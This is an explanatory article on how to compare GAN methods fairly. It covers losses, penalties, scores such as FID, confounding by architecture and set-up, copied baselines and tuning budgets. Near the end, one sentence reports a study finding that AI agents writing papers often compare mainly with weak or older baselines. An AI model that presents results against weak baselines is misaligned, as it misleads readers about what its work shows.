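# Fair comparison of GANs: holding architecture, inputs and hyperparameters fixed

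## What does it mean to say that one GAN method is better than another?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of examples, usually photographs, to produce new ones of the same kind. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the idea, and over the next five years researchers proposed many variants, with other loss functions, penalties on one of the GAN's two networks, or rules for rescaling its weights. A paper that proposes a variant usually includes a table in which the new variant scores better than older ones. That table alone does not show that the variant caused the difference, because the runs often differed in other ways too, such as network size, image preparation or scoring method.

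### The game

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the real collection and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between them. One update changes the discriminator's weights so that its output moves toward 1 on real images and toward 0 on generated ones, and the next changes the generator's weights so that the discriminator's output on generated images goes up. A single formula covers both halves:

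$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over real images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ an average over random inputs. If $p_{data}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_g$ the distribution of generated images, the best possible discriminator against a fixed generator is $p_{data}(x)/(p_{data}(x)+p_g(x))$. With this discriminator in the formula, the generator minimizes $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero only when they coincide. In theory, training ends with a generator that reproduces the data distribution and a discriminator that outputs ½ for every image.

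In practice nothing guarantees this. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes GAN training as a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which its own updates cannot change. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example in which one player adjusts $x$ to lower $xy$ while another adjusts $y$ to lower $-xy$. Gradient descent then circles the solution at zero and never settles there. As a result, anyone comparing methods cannot use the training loss to measure progress, since a generator's loss can rise when its images get worse or when the discriminator gets better.

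### The losses and the penalties

The formula above has a weakness early in training. The generated images are still poor, $D(G(z))$ is close to 0, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat there, so the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed what later authors call the non-saturating loss, whose purpose is to keep the gradient strong when the discriminator rejects an image with confidence:

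$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]$$

For a generated image with $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, the original generator loss has a slope of size 0.01 and the non-saturating loss has a slope of size 0.99. Both slopes are with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before the final squashing into the range from 0 to 1.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total cost of carrying the mass of one distribution over to another, where cost is mass times distance. The losses become

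$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

and their purpose is to give the generator a usable gradient even when real and generated images do not overlap at all. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. The Wasserstein distance is $\theta$ and shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until they touch. The discriminator, which in this setting goes by the name of critic, may output any real number, but it has to be 1-Lipschitz: between two images its output may not change by more than the distance between them.

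The least-squares loss comes from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*:

$$L_D = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_x[(D(x)-1)^2] + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))^2], \qquad L_G = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z[(D(G(z))-1)^2]$$

The least-squares loss is meant to pull in generated images that already pass as real but still lie far from the data, which the logarithmic losses leave largely unchanged. Two large comparison studies, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) and *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019), print the formula with a minus sign in front of the first term. Minimising that version would drive the discriminator's output on real images away from 1, so the error is presumably in the text and not in the code.

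The Lipschitz condition needs some mechanism to enforce it. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every critic weight to the range from -0.01 to 0.01 and themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, instead adds the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

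to the critic's loss, with $\hat x$ a random point on the line between a real and a generated image and $\lambda = 10$, so that the critic's slope stays near 1 along those lines. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed, divides each weight matrix $W$ of the discriminator by $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector; since the stretching factors of successive layers multiply, this caps the slope of the whole network at 1, provided the activation functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, still lists clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation as the practical ways to limit a critic's slope. It adds that such control does not remove mode collapse, the failure in which a generator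 produces only a few kinds of image.

GAN losses and penalties can be combined freely. WGAN-GP, for example, uses the Wasserstein loss with the gradient penalty, so comparing it with an ordinary GAN changes both the loss and the penalty.

### Why GANs have no likelihood to compare

Statisticians usually compare generative models by likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to real examples held back from training. Nobody can calculate this for a GAN, because the generator produces images without providing a formula for their density $p_g(x)$. To get the density at a given photograph, one would have to find every input $z$ that the generator maps to it.

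Often the generator's distribution has no density. Miyato and colleagues used a $z$ of 128 numbers, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The generator's outputs therefore fill at most a 128-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a held-out photograph will almost always lie off that surface. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual likelihood-based divergence is then undefined or infinite. Adding random noise to every pixel fixes this, but the amount that maximises likelihood is large, around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the example they cite. That much noise blurs the images, and researchers who report likelihoods computed with it leave it out of the samples they print.

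In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood of test images by placing a small Gaussian on each generated sample and measuring the combined density at those images. On handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225, against 214 for the best of three rival models. On a set of faces, it came second, with 2,057 against 2,110. They warned that the procedure has high variance and works badly in high dimensions. Lucic and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that a model can have a high likelihood and produce poor-looking images, or the reverse.

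Arjovsky and colleagues found that the Wasserstein critic's loss falls as the samples improve, but losses from critics with different architectures can't be compared directly. The loss estimates the Wasserstein distance only up to an unknown factor, which depends on the critic's architecture.

People can also judge the generated images. Salimans and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The workers' verdicts changed drastically when they received feedback on their mistakes. Researchers therefore settled on scores that a program computes from a large batch of generated images.

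### Three scores computed from samples

The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The program passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained beforehand to classify photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer. It summarises these features by a mean vector $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, once for the real images ($r$) and once for the generated ones ($g$), and computes

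$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images on the real side and 50,000 samples on the generated side.

With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula simplifies to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 3 for half the real images and 7 for the other half, so its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2.

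- Generator A produces 4 and 8 in equal shares. Its mean is 6 and its standard deviation 2, so its FID is $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$.
- Generator B produces 5 every time. The mean is exactly right, but the standard deviation is 0, and the FID is $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$.
- Generator C produces 4 four times out of five and 9 the fifth time. Its mean is 5, its standard deviation is 2, and its FID is 0.

B correctly scores worse than A because its output lacks variety. C gets a perfect score without ever producing a value that occurs among the real images, which shows how much information is lost in the summary.

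*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same kind of features but compares pairs of images with the function $k(x,y) = (x^{\top}y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. KID is the average of $k$ over pairs of real images, plus the average over pairs of generated images, minus twice the average over mixed pairs. The cube makes KID sensitive to skewness as well as to mean and variance, and for generator C it is 144, not 0. KID also has an unbiased estimator. FID lacks one, so FIDs computed from different numbers of images are not comparable.

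The older Inception Score of Salimans and colleagues is $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\Vert\,p(y))])$, where $p(y|x)$ holds the class probabilities that Inception assigns to a generated image, $p(y)$ is their average over all generated images, and KL measures the difference between the two. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes. It does not use the real images, and it can be higher for a poor generator than for real images. On photographs of bedrooms, Bińkowski and colleagues measured 2.36 for the real test images and 2.40 for a generator whose FID was 292.77.

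### What goes into a score

Whichever of these a paper reports, the number is the output of a whole experiment:

$$S = F(m, a, d, h, r, e)$$

The *method* $m$ is the claimed contribution, such as a loss or a penalty. The *architecture* $a$ is the layout of the two networks, and the inputs $d$ are the training images and any rescaling applied to them. The *hyperparameters* $h$ are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update) or the penalty weight $\lambda$. Random seeds $r$ fix the starting weights and the samples, and $e$ is the scoring procedure. Lucic and colleagues give nearly the same list. They write that, with the metric fixed, one algorithm can get very different scores as the architecture, hyperparameters, random initialisation or data set varies.

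A reader who subtracts the older method's score (the baseline) from the new one learns how much $F$ changed when every argument was free to change. To see what that does, keep only method and architecture:

$$F(m_1,a_1) - F(m_2,a_2) = \underbrace{F(m_1,a_1) - F(m_2,a_1)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{F(m_2,a_1) - F(m_2,a_2)}_{\text{architecture}}$$

The difference in scores isolates the effect of the method only when the architecture contributes nothing to it, either because both experiments use the same architecture or because somebody has shown that switching architectures doesn't change the score. Otherwise the architecture is a confounder, a difference between the experiments that could explain the gap by itself.

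Bińkowski and colleagues happened to publish all four corners of such a square. They compared WGAN-GP with their own MMD GAN, whose loss resembles KID but works on features that the critic learns during training. Each ran with a small critic (16 filters in the first layer) and a large one (64 filters). These are the FIDs on the bedroom photographs:

| Critic | MMD GAN | WGAN-GP | MMD GAN minus WGAN-GP |
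|---|---|---|---|
| 16 filters | 86.47 | 292.77 | -206.30 |
| 64 filters | 31.95 | 41.39 | -9.44 |

MMD GAN scores better in both rows. But if one paper had reported only the small MMD GAN and another only the large WGAN-GP, the difference would be 86.47 - 41.39 = +45.08, and WGAN-GP would look better. In terms of the formula, the architecture effect of +251.38 outweighs the method effect of -206.30.

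The size of the method effect also differs between rows by a factor of more than twenty. So a matched comparison, which holds everything except the method equal, measures the method's effect only at the setting tested, and the effect may be quite different at other settings. These rows are also not perfectly matched. The MMD critic has 16 outputs, while the WGAN-GP critic has one. Bińkowski and colleagues also set the penalty weight to 1 instead of the recommended 10 because 1 worked slightly better with MMD models. If they used the same value for WGAN-GP, as their description suggests, that choice may have favored the MMD models.

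An extra training run can help to check some confounders. When Gulrajani and colleagues compared their penalty with weight clipping, they wanted to use Adam, but the clipping experiments had used RMSProp, which has a different rule for turning gradients into weight updates. They therefore trained the penalised version with each. It scored better than clipping even with RMSProp and the old learning rate, and better still with Adam, so the change of optimiser cannot fully explain the improvement. Kurach and colleagues did a similar check on the choice of metric, though only for rankings. FID and KID ordered their models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.994 and 0.995 on two data sets. Miyato and colleagues, however, trained WGAN-GP with its own loss and the other methods with the standard one, so any gap between WGAN-GP and spectral normalisation in those runs combines the effect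 of the loss with that of the method for limiting the slope.

Which settings count as part of the method, and which should be held fixed, depends on the claim. The paper by Heusel and colleagues that introduced FID was mainly about giving the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates, so holding those rates equal would remove the method being tested. Instead, they searched for good rates for both the separate-rate method and the single-rate baseline. With a standard convolutional architecture, separate rates lowered the FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on celebrity faces, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

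### Cause, record and budget

Saying that one GAN method is better than another can mean that the method itself causes the improvement, that the complete system using it has a better score, or that it is the better choice for someone with little computing power. Papers often use one table of scores to support all three claims.

Finding out whether a method itself causes an improvement requires holding everything else fixed. Kurach and colleagues designed their study around this question, varying only the penalty or normalisation scheme in one set of experiments, only the loss in another, and only the architecture in a third.

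Someone who only wants the best generator for a given data set can combine any loss, network and settings, as long as the results are compared on the same data with the same scoring procedure. But a record score doesn't show which of those choices produced the improvement. Gulrajani and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10 for WGAN-GP, in a table that gives 6.16 for DCGAN, the standard convolutional GAN of the time. The 7.86 was obtained with a new residual network, which is deeper and has shortcuts between layers, while the 6.16 comes from another group's paper. They were open about this, and state in the same section that with equivalent architectures their method gives "comparable sample quality to the standard GAN objective". A reader who credits the gradient penalty with the full 1.70-point difference has therefore misread the table.

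"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" makes a separate causal claim, that the gradient penalty lets more architectures train at all. The experiment trained 200 randomly drawn architectures on small images, each with both WGAN-GP and a standard GAN. With success defined as an Inception Score above 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both methods, 11 with neither, and none with only the standard GAN. This is good evidence that the penalty improves stability within the sampled family of networks, which the paper says was chosen to show a regime where the method works.

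A practitioner choosing a GAN method also has to consider how much compute it needs. Lucic and colleagues found that most variants reach similar FIDs after enough tuning, which is little help to someone who can do only a few runs. For that person, a comparison that deliberately uses different architectures can be the right one. On CIFAR-10, Bińkowski and colleagues found that MMD GANs with the small critic roughly matched WGAN-GP with the large one, and the small networks typically trained about twice as fast. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the critic size also differs, but it helps a practitioner with limited compute choose between the two.

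Kurach and colleagues compared GAN methods by how much tuning they need. They simulated a practitioner who tries a limited number of hyperparameter settings and keeps the best result, then averaged over 1,000 simulations. In one example, the non-saturating loss with the gradient penalty needed at least six settings to get below an FID of 100, while spectral normalisation gave a lower FID after two. They recommend spectral normalisation for this reason. They also observed that another 100,000 training steps would probably improve the gradient-penalty models, so the recommendation could change with longer training.

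## How much do scores for the same GAN differ between papers?

We can see how much a score depends on things other than the method by comparing the scores that different papers report under the same method name. BigGAN is useful for this because many later papers used it as their baseline. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN to generate images of a requested class, and showed that GANs improve greatly with larger networks and larger batches (a batch is the set of images used for one weight update). BigGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 is 14.73 in that paper, 7.27 in a 2020 paper and 4.16 in a 2022 paper.

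### BigGAN on CIFAR-10

The FID of 14.73 comes from one sentence in an appendix. Brock and colleagues were mainly interested in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, they reused a configuration from their ImageNet experiments, including its batch size of 2,048. The sentence also gives an Inception Score of 9.22, but not the reference set (the real images used to compute the FID) or the number of generated images. The FID became a standard baseline, although it was probably not the best score BigGAN could reach on small photographs.

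Several groups later trained BigGAN themselves. *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports 20.42, using the open-source code of Kurach and colleagues. *Omni-GAN* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports 7.27. *Manifold Learning Benefits GANs* (2021) lists two FIDs for one BigGAN model, apparently one against the training images and one against held-out images. *StudioGAN* (Kang, Shin and Park, 2022), a software library that implements about 30 GANs, reports 4.16, averaged over three training runs.

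| Source of the BigGAN score | FID | Inception Score | Real images in the FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock and colleagues | 14.73 | 9.22 | not given with the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20.42 | – | 10,000 test images |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7.27 | 9.19 | 50,000 training images |
| *Manifold Learning Benefits GANs* | 8.16 and 12.16 | 9.36 | apparently training and held-out images |
| Kang and colleagues | 4.16 | 9.97 | 50,000 training images |

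The highest FID is almost five times the lowest. Part of the spread probably comes from differences in scoring. Zhou and colleagues report nearly the same Inception Score as the original paper but half the FID. A different reference set could produce this pattern, because the Inception Score is computed without the real images. In *Manifold Learning Benefits GANs*, the two reference sets give FIDs 4.00 apart, which would account for about half of the 7.46-point difference between 14.73 and 7.27. The reference set can't explain the difference between 7.27 and 4.16, because both groups compared 50,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images.

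Training settings also affect the score. The 7.27 is one of four BigGAN scores that Zhou and colleagues report. The FID was 7.77 with weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), 5.46 with random alterations of the training images, and 7.97 with both.

Kang and colleagues suspect that their lower score comes from different hyperparameters, small implementation details, and two ways of handling batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations by their mean and variance. The first, standing statistics, computes the mean and variance from many batches of generated images before the final sampling. The second, synchronised batch normalisation, pools them over all processors during training.

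Neither standing statistics nor pooling over processors seems a likely reason for the gap to 14.73. Brock and colleagues introduced standing statistics in the BigGAN paper and also pooled over processors. Kang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on a single processor, so they had nothing to pool, and in their test BigGAN's FID varied only between 4.12 and 4.65 depending on the choice of statistics. Unless the original CIFAR-10 run departed from the BigGAN paper's general set-up, the hyperparameters, the small details and the reference set are more likely reasons.

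### Where StudioGAN improved on the published scores, and where it failed

Kang and colleagues checked their library by comparing its scores with published ones for several GANs. SNGAN uses spectral normalisation, and PD-GAN adds a discriminator that takes the class label into account. SAGAN has self-attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues' CR-GAN penalises the discriminator if its output changes when an image is shifted or flipped. These are some of the results.

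| Method | Data | Published FID | StudioGAN FID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, residual network | CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 9.51 | -12.19 |
| WGAN-GP | CIFAR-10 | 40.1 | 36.84 | -3.26 |
| PD-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 17.5 | 29.79 | +12.29 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 14.73 | 4.16 | -10.57 |
| CR-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 11.48 | 7.18 | -4.30 |
| StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 2.42 | 2.31 | -0.11 |
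| SNGAN | ImageNet | 27.62 | 28.39 | +0.77 |
| SAGAN | ImageNet | 18.28 | 51.82 | +33.54 |
| BigGAN, batch of 2,048 | ImageNet | 8.7 | 8.35 | -0.35 |

In the full table, 11 of the 13 CIFAR-10 methods with a published FID scored better in StudioGAN, and the median change was a fall of 2.47 points. BigGAN's CIFAR-10 score fell by more than two thirds, but its ImageNet score hardly changed, which would make sense if BigGAN's developers had focused on ImageNet.

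The worst failure to reproduce a published score is SAGAN on ImageNet. Kang and colleagues say their SAGAN differs from their SNGAN only in its self-attention layers and learning rates, and their SNGAN came within a point of its published score. SAGAN was 9.34 points ahead of SNGAN in the published results but 23.43 points behind in StudioGAN's. This is weak evidence that self-attention hurts, because each ImageNet score in StudioGAN comes from a single training run, and SAGAN's may have gone wrong.

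Kang and colleagues traced StyleGAN2's discrepancies to data preparation, but they do not know what caused the others. Some results still differed after they matched the model, hyperparameters and data processing as well as they could. They write that "pinpointing exact causes is extremely demanding" because software libraries, data sets and minor details vary from paper to paper. In their experience, even the order in which a program loads data onto the graphics processor can change a training result considerably. They also cite Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), *Feature Quantization Improves GAN Training*, on the difficulty of reproducing BigGAN's ImageNet results even with its released code.

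Scores for the same GAN also differ within StudioGAN. CR-GAN has an FID of 7.18 in the reproduction table but 3.16 in the paper's main benchmark. Three other BigGAN-based methods also score higher in the reproduction table, and all four differences are between 3.8 and 4.1 points, close to the 4.00-point difference between the two reference sets in *Manifold Learning Benefits GANs*. The most likely explanation is that the reproduction table used held-out images for these four methods, to match the original papers, although Kang and colleagues say they used the training images in every experiment. Comparing BigGAN's 4.16 with CR-GAN's 7.18 in the reproduction table would suggest that consistency regularisation makes BigGAN worse, whereas in the main benchmark it improves BigGAN's FID by 1.00.

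WGAN-GP varies even more. Its CIFAR-10 FID is 36.84 in StudioGAN's reproduction table and 53.98 in the benchmark. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports 26.25 for the weights that StudioGAN released, though these may not be the weights behind the 53.98. For most of the other released models, the paper's score was close to the reported one. For example, MHGAN, another BigGAN variant, scored 4.22 against a reported 3.95.

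### Copying the original set-up

Lee and Town (2020) give good evidence that published GAN scores are not close to arbitrary. In *Mimicry*, a smaller software library, they copied each paper's architecture, training conditions and evaluation method for six GANs, including the number of real and generated images. They trained each model on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds.

| Method | Published FID | Mimicry FID | Difference | Real / generated images |
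|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 28.12 | 28.95 | +0.83 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| WGAN-GP | 29.3 | 26.08 | -3.22 | 50,000 / 50,000 |
| SNGAN | 21.7 | 23.90 | +2.20 | 10,000 / 5,000 |
| PD-GAN | 17.5 | 17.84 | +0.34 | 10,000 / 5,000 |
| SSGAN | 17.88 | 17.61 | -0.27 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| InfoMax-GAN | 17.39 | 17.14 | -0.25 | 50,000 / 10,000 |

Four of the six reproduced scores are within one point of the published ones. Lee and Town count all six as successful reproductions, which is a little generous for SNGAN because its difference of 2.20 is eleven times the standard deviation over their three seeds. The PD-GAN row is the most informative, since StudioGAN got 29.79 for the same model, whose published score is 17.5.

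The two libraries had different aims. Lee and Town wanted to recover the old scores, whereas Kang and colleagues credit some of their low scores to dedicated hyperparameter selection and a more stable implementation of spectral normalisation. StudioGAN's 9.51 for SNGAN and the published 21.7 can therefore both be correct for their own set-ups. But copying a set-up requires a full description of it, and Kurach and colleagues found that papers often omit design decisions even for popular architectures.

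Lee and Town also show how easily a score changes when the method stays the same. They trained WGAN-GP for 50,000 steps, as in the published experiment, and then continued to 100,000. Its FID fell from 26.08 to 23.13, which is 6.17 points below the published score, with the same loss, penalty and network. They then trained four of the GANs under common settings, computing FID from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and SNGAN's FID went from 23.90 to 16.77.

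### Gaps between methods from different papers

Suppose one paper reports an FID of 12 for method A and another reports 9 for method B. BigGAN's score differs by 10.57 between its original paper and StudioGAN, so a gap of 3 would not be surprising even if A and B were the same method. Without knowing more about the two set-ups, we can't tell from the gap which method is better.

The ranking of SSGAN and InfoMax-GAN, which each add an extra training task to SNGAN, reverses between set-ups. InfoMax-GAN is ahead by 0.49 in the published scores, but SSGAN is ahead by 0.47 under the common settings of Lee and Town (14.65 against 15.12, where lower is better). This doesn't settle which is better in general, since Lee and Town tried only one set of hyperparameters per data set, but it does show that the published gap was too small for the ranking to hold in another set-up.

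The main experiment in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) adds the FID itself to SNGAN's loss and keeps everything else the same. The FID on held-out images falls from 21.81 to 11.48, and this comparison is sound because the two models are otherwise matched. The paper also concludes that the modified SNGAN can beat BigGAN, using a BigGAN score of 14.73 taken from a third paper. That conclusion is weak because it depends on a gap of 3.25 points, less than a third of the difference between two published BigGAN scores.

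The more two papers' set-ups differ, the larger the gap between their scores must be to show that one GAN is better. If the papers share their code, settings and scoring, a much smaller gap can be enough. Some gaps are too large for differences in set-up to plausibly explain. DCGAN has a published FID of 28.12 on CIFAR-10 and StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation has 2.42, so it is clear even without a matched comparison that the later system generates better images.

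### Why a copied baseline tends to favour the newer paper

Authors often take the baseline's score from an older paper and train only their own method. If $s$ stands for the whole set-up apart from the method, the gap in the authors' table splits in the same way as it did for architecture alone:

$$F(m_{new},s_{new}) - F(m_{old},s_{old}) = \underbrace{F(m_{new},s_{new}) - F(m_{old},s_{new})}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{F(m_{old},s_{new}) - F(m_{old},s_{old})}_{\text{set-up}}$$

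The set-up term is how much the old method's score would change if the authors retrained it themselves. Zhang and colleagues printed both the BigGAN scores they copied and the ones they got by training BigGAN themselves, so readers can calculate this term. Their abstract uses the copied scores.

| Data | Gap with copied baseline | Method | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.66 - 8.73 = -2.07 | 6.66 - 7.75 = -1.09 | 7.75 - 8.73 = -0.98 |
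| CIFAR-10 | 11.48 - 14.73 = -3.25 | 11.48 - 20.42 = -8.94 | 20.42 - 14.73 = +5.69 |

Using the copied baseline nearly doubles the apparent gain on ImageNet but hides most of the gain on CIFAR-10, so copying does not always help the newer method. *Improved Consistency Regularization for GANs* (2020), a follow-up paper, uses the same BigGAN code and still lists the copied 14.73 and 8.73 as the baseline.

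The set-up term is likely to be negative more often than positive, because later authors have better software, more training tricks and often more computing power. Lucic and colleagues concluded that larger computing budgets and more tuning can produce gains that look like algorithmic progress. Authors can also keep adjusting their own method until it beats the copied score, which stays fixed. A method that never beats the old score is less likely to appear in a paper.

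StudioGAN's reproduction table gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. StudioGAN's versions of 11 of the 13 CIFAR-10 methods score better than the published originals. A component that does nothing would therefore appear to improve those 11 methods if it were added to them in StudioGAN and the results were compared with the published scores. Some of the apparent improvement would come from differences in scoring rather than training, but a reader couldn't tell this from the table.

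Some groups avoided the problem by retraining the baselines. *ContraGAN* (2020) re-implemented twelve GANs because published FIDs were inconsistent, and its CIFAR-10 scores for older methods were better than the original ones. Weak baselines remain common in other fields. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds that many papers written by AI agents compare mainly with older or easier methods.

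Training the baseline again doesn't guarantee a fair result, though, because authors have less reason to tune it than to tune their own method. The BigGAN that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 20.42 on CIFAR-10, well behind the published 14.73, and adding consistency regularisation improved its score by 8.94 points. In StudioGAN's benchmark, where BigGAN scored 4.16 without the method, the improvement was 1.00. The method improved the score in both comparisons, so it probably does help BigGAN on CIFAR-10, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how good the baseline was.

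## Should rival methods share hyperparameter values or a tuning budget?

Authors who say they trained every method with "the same hyperparameters" may mean that they used identical values, such as a learning rate of 0.0002. They may also mean that they gave each method the same tuning budget, trying the same number of settings for each and reporting its best score. The two approaches can produce different rankings of the same methods. An equal budget is usually fairer when the methods differ in their loss or penalty, but the result then depends on the size of the budget and the ranges searched.

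### The case for identical values, and where it fails

Identical values are cheap, since each method needs only one training run, and readers can check them against a single list. In one situation they also give strong evidence. Suppose that $h_{old}$ is the best setting for the old method and that the new method has a lower FID at this setting. Then

$$\min_h F(m_{new},h) \;\le\; F(m_{new},h_{old}) \;<\; F(m_{old},h_{old}) \;=\; \min_h F(m_{old},h)$$

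so the new method would also win if somebody tuned both of them fully. This makes identical values a good choice for testing a small addition to a well-tuned baseline.

If the shared values are the best ones for the new method, its win doesn't show that it is better, because the old method might overtake it with values of its own. Suppose methods A and B both have a best FID of 30, but A reaches it at a learning rate of 0.0001 and B at 0.001. Each gets 20 points worse if the rate is wrong by a factor of ten. A then leads by 20 points at a shared rate of 0.0001, and B leads by 20 points at 0.001. Researchers who tune the shared rate on only one of the methods therefore decide which one wins, perhaps without noticing.

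GAN losses seem to need different values. For one set of experiments with the DCGAN architecture and the usual Adam optimiser, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) lists learning rates of 0.00002 for the WGAN generator and 0.0002 for its discriminator, but 0.0001 for both networks in WGAN-GP. Miyato and colleagues ran every method in their comparison at the same six settings, some of which came from earlier papers, including the one on WGAN-GP. WGAN-GP failed to train good models at the high learning rates and high momentum, but spectral normalisation still worked fairly well. A paper that used only one of those aggressive settings would have reported a large advantage for spectral normalisation. Miyato and colleagues also compared each method at its own best setting, so a setting at which WGAN-GP failed used up only one of its six attempts.

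Some hyperparameters have no counterpart in the other methods, such as WGAN's clipping value, which an ordinary GAN lacks. The same symbol can also stand for different hyperparameters. In the tables of Lucic and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the weight of the gradient penalty for WGAN-GP but a learning rate for a method called BEGAN.

Researchers who compare optimisers, such as Adam and RMSProp, have run into the same problem. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, point out that hyperparameters with similar names can have different units, so even giving two optimisers the same search range is not neutral. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best weight decay for training language models was about 0.6 with the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 with AdamW, the usual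 choice, so fixing it at 0.1 for both would favour AdamW.

### The case for an equal budget

With an equal tuning budget, each method can use values that suit it, and the comparison resembles what a practitioner does when choosing a method for a new data set. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Testing a hundred settings for each of eight methods on four data sets takes 3,200 training runs, which is more than many groups can manage. Researchers in other fields often skip tuning too. *Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024), a benchmark of systems that generate rows of data tables, notes that most surveys in its field report scores only at default hyperparameters. The benchmark allows up to 300 trials for each split of each data set.

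An equal tuning budget also doesn't account for earlier tuning. Brock and colleagues tried every combination of seven learning rates for each of BigGAN's two networks, or 49 settings. They also tried nine strengths of a gradient penalty, six levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a layer) and five values of an Adam parameter. If they ran these sweeps separately, they tried 69 settings in all. A later author who starts from BigGAN's published values benefits from this search without counting it toward the budget. For a similar reason, Lucic and colleagues didn't search only near the values that each method's authors recommend, because the community has already tuned several popular models, which might make the comparison unfair.

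### Eight models, one hundred settings each

Lucic and colleagues carried out the best-known equal-budget comparison of GANs, first released in 2017 and published in revised form in 2018. It covers seven GANs:

- MM GAN, with the original minimax loss, and NS GAN, with the non-saturating loss
- LSGAN, with the least-squares loss
- WGAN, with weight clipping, and WGAN-GP, with the gradient penalty
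- DRAGAN, which applies a gradient penalty near the real images
- BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it

For contrast they added a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild images without any discriminator.

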